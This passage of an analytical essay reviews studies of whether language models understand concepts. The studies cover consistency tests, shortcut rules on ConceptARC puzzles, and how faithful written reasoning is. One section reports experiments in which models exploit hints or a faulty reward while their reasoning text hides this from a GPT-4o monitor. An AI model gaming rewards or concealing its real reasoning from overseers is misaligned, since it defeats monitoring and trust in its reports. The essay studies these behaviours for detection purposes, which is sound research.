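The paper's own figures for classification are twice as large because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. Their overall rate of 0.55 is therefore an error rate of 27.5%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this scaling for making the results look worse. But the post halves all three columns, although, according to the paper's caption, only the classification values were scaled. The models' error rate on the other two tasks was therefore about 40%, not the 20% that the post gives.

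The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts make mistakes on the three tasks. They give examples of errors that they think no such person would make, but these examples don't show how much of the 40% consists of such errors. The post's author still suspects that people would do better than the models.

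Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a single correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding. They simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications, then checked the models on ten more questions. The stricter tests improved the results only modestly. This weakens the objection about memorised definitions, but not the one about the missing human scores.

A more basic problem is that the formal definition treats any wrong answer as evidence of a wrong interpretation. People who know exactly what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables. If such slips counted as part of a person's interpretation, nobody would have the correct one, and no exam could show that they did. If we disregard slips in people, we should disregard them in models too. GPT-4o recognized that its own word didn't rhyme, which suggests that at least some of its errors came from failing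 to follow a rule it could apply elsewhere.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues used two further tests that don't need people to mark the answers. In the first, a model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether the text fits the concept. This can reveal conflicting ideas of a slant rhyme, for instance, but not a wrong idea that the model applies consistently. With the same scaling undone, the models' judgments conflicted with what they had set out to write in 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

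The second test starts with a question from MMLU that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions and answers them, then grades its answers. It also writes slightly wrong answers and grades those, so a model can't do well by approving everything. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time on average.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate at which a model's grades disagree with its own answers a lower bound on the true rate of misunderstanding. They argue that every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grade, and that the test misses wrong answers that the model approves. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote its own question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins but later graded that answer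 as wrong.

Claude clearly made an error in this example, but it could have miscounted the generations while understanding what third cousins are. The 31% is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if such slips count as misunderstanding. It is also unclear why o3-mini was almost never inconsistent in the first test but was inconsistent 33% of the time in the second. The tests cover different concepts, and the second requires a model to write deliberately wrong answers, so the two rates may not measure the same weakness.

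These results fit other evidence that models' knowledge can be uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* groups them with the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. The same survey reports that reasoning models do much better on some tasks where earlier models were shallow, although their accuracy still depends on how probable the correct output is. Mancoridis and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, so the rates they found may not hold for the models of late 2026.

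### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A model may fail because of how researchers present the task, even if it has the ability they want to test. It can also succeed by using a shortcut, without having that ability.

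In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found signs of both errors in one experiment. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models for both the rule and the finished grid, then judged whether the rule used the intended idea.

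In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. The models received the colours as numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it ignored where the colours were in the grid and depended on the arbitrary numbers that stood for them.

With the grids given as numbers, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Accuracy alone would have made o3 look slightly better than people at finding the intended ideas.

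When the models saw the grids as pictures, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. Only 29.2% of o3's finished grids were correct, although it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles. The models often had trouble reading the size of a grid from a picture, so they could identify the rule and still produce the wrong output.

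The comparison with people is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw only pictures, so they had no number codes to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given numbers might use similar shortcuts. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that high accuracy on these puzzles shows humanlike reasoning, and their results count against that assumption even if people would use the same shortcuts.

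People fail some of the tests that researchers use to argue that models don't understand. Crowdworkers got about a quarter of the HANS items wrong, and students did much worse on exam questions when "none of the above" was the correct option. These errors don't mean that the crowdworkers don't understand English or that the students don't understand the exam subject, so similar errors by a model aren't enough to show that it lacks understanding.

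Samuel Bowman warned in 2022 that critics can understate what language models can do by citing the failures of older systems. Later models, for example, scored far higher on Adversarial SQuAD than those of 2017. The original result is still good evidence about the 2017 models and how training on SQuAD affected them, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't read.

### What a model's written reasoning can show

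Many current models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Researchers can read this text to find out whether a model used a shortcut, but only if it describes what actually produced the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments showing that it often doesn't, especially when the prompt contains a hint from an apparent authority.

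Researchers created three kinds of shortcut for mathematics problems. In the first, they began the prompt with a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was always correct. In the second, they numbered each question with its correct answer and trained the model on many such questions. In the third, they rewarded the model during training for any answer that was either correct or divisible by 5. They created similar shortcuts for questions about computer code.

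For the first two kinds, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it was correct with the hint but wrong once they removed it. This is better evidence than the written reasoning, because it shows what happens when the hint is missing. The test can still misclassify answers, because a model's answers to a hard problem can vary by chance. A model that ignored the hint and solved a problem 30% of the time would be right with the hint and wrong without it in 21% of pairs of attempts.

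The researchers then tried to detect the shortcuts in two ways. In one, GPT-4o read the written reasoning and judged whether the model had taken a shortcut. In the other, they stopped the model after each step of its reasoning and measured how far it had already settled on an answer. For this they used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives each possible continuation *a* at the point where it states its answer. The entropy is 0.69 if two continuations are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Low entropy early in the reasoning suggests that the later steps made little difference to the answer.

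The table gives F1 scores for how well each method detected shortcuts in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The scores are based on which answers each method flagged as shortcuts.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reads the reasoning | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 64.1 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics, answer as question number | 62.2 | 90.4 |
| Mathematics, faulty reward | 60.2 | 90.6 |
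| Code, professor's hint | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Code, answer placed before the question | 38.4 | 74.8 |
| Code, faulty reward | 52.2 | 79.6 |

GPT-4o missed many of the shortcuts or wrongly flagged honest answers, so plausible written reasoning doesn't show how a model reached its answer. Early commitment to an answer was usually a much better sign of a shortcut, though it barely helped with the professor's hint on code. It also doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, since a model may have good reasons to commit early to an easy answer.

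Zhang and colleagues' results show that a shortcut can change a model's answer without being obvious to a model that reads the reasoning text. But the researchers trained the models to exploit two of the three shortcuts, and both models they compared were small, with three and four billion parameters, so the results don't show how often larger commercial models hide shortcuts in their reasoning.

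### Looking inside the model

Entropy shows when a model settles on an answer but not how it finds one. To learn how, researchers have to examine the network's internal parts and change them. Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention heads from attending to irrelevant sentences, and the resulting recovery in accuracy identified part of the cause of the errors. They could not have identified it from the wrong answers alone.

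Internal evidence can also distinguish between methods that give the same answers. On one account, language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that are more accurate together than any one is alone. To add 38 and 45, for example, one rule might give a last digit of 3 and another a total near 80. Together these give 83, the same result as adding column by column and carrying the 1. A test made of ordinary sums wouldn't distinguish the two methods if the rules covered every sum in the test.

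If researchers found such rules inside a model, they could work out which sums the rules don't cover and test those next. Failing those sums would show that the model hadn't learned addition in general. If the rules covered every sum, the model would have a reliable way to add that differs from the one taught in school. Mitchell and Krakauer would allow that this might be another kind of understanding, but someone who thinks understanding requires a compact general method would say it isn't understanding.
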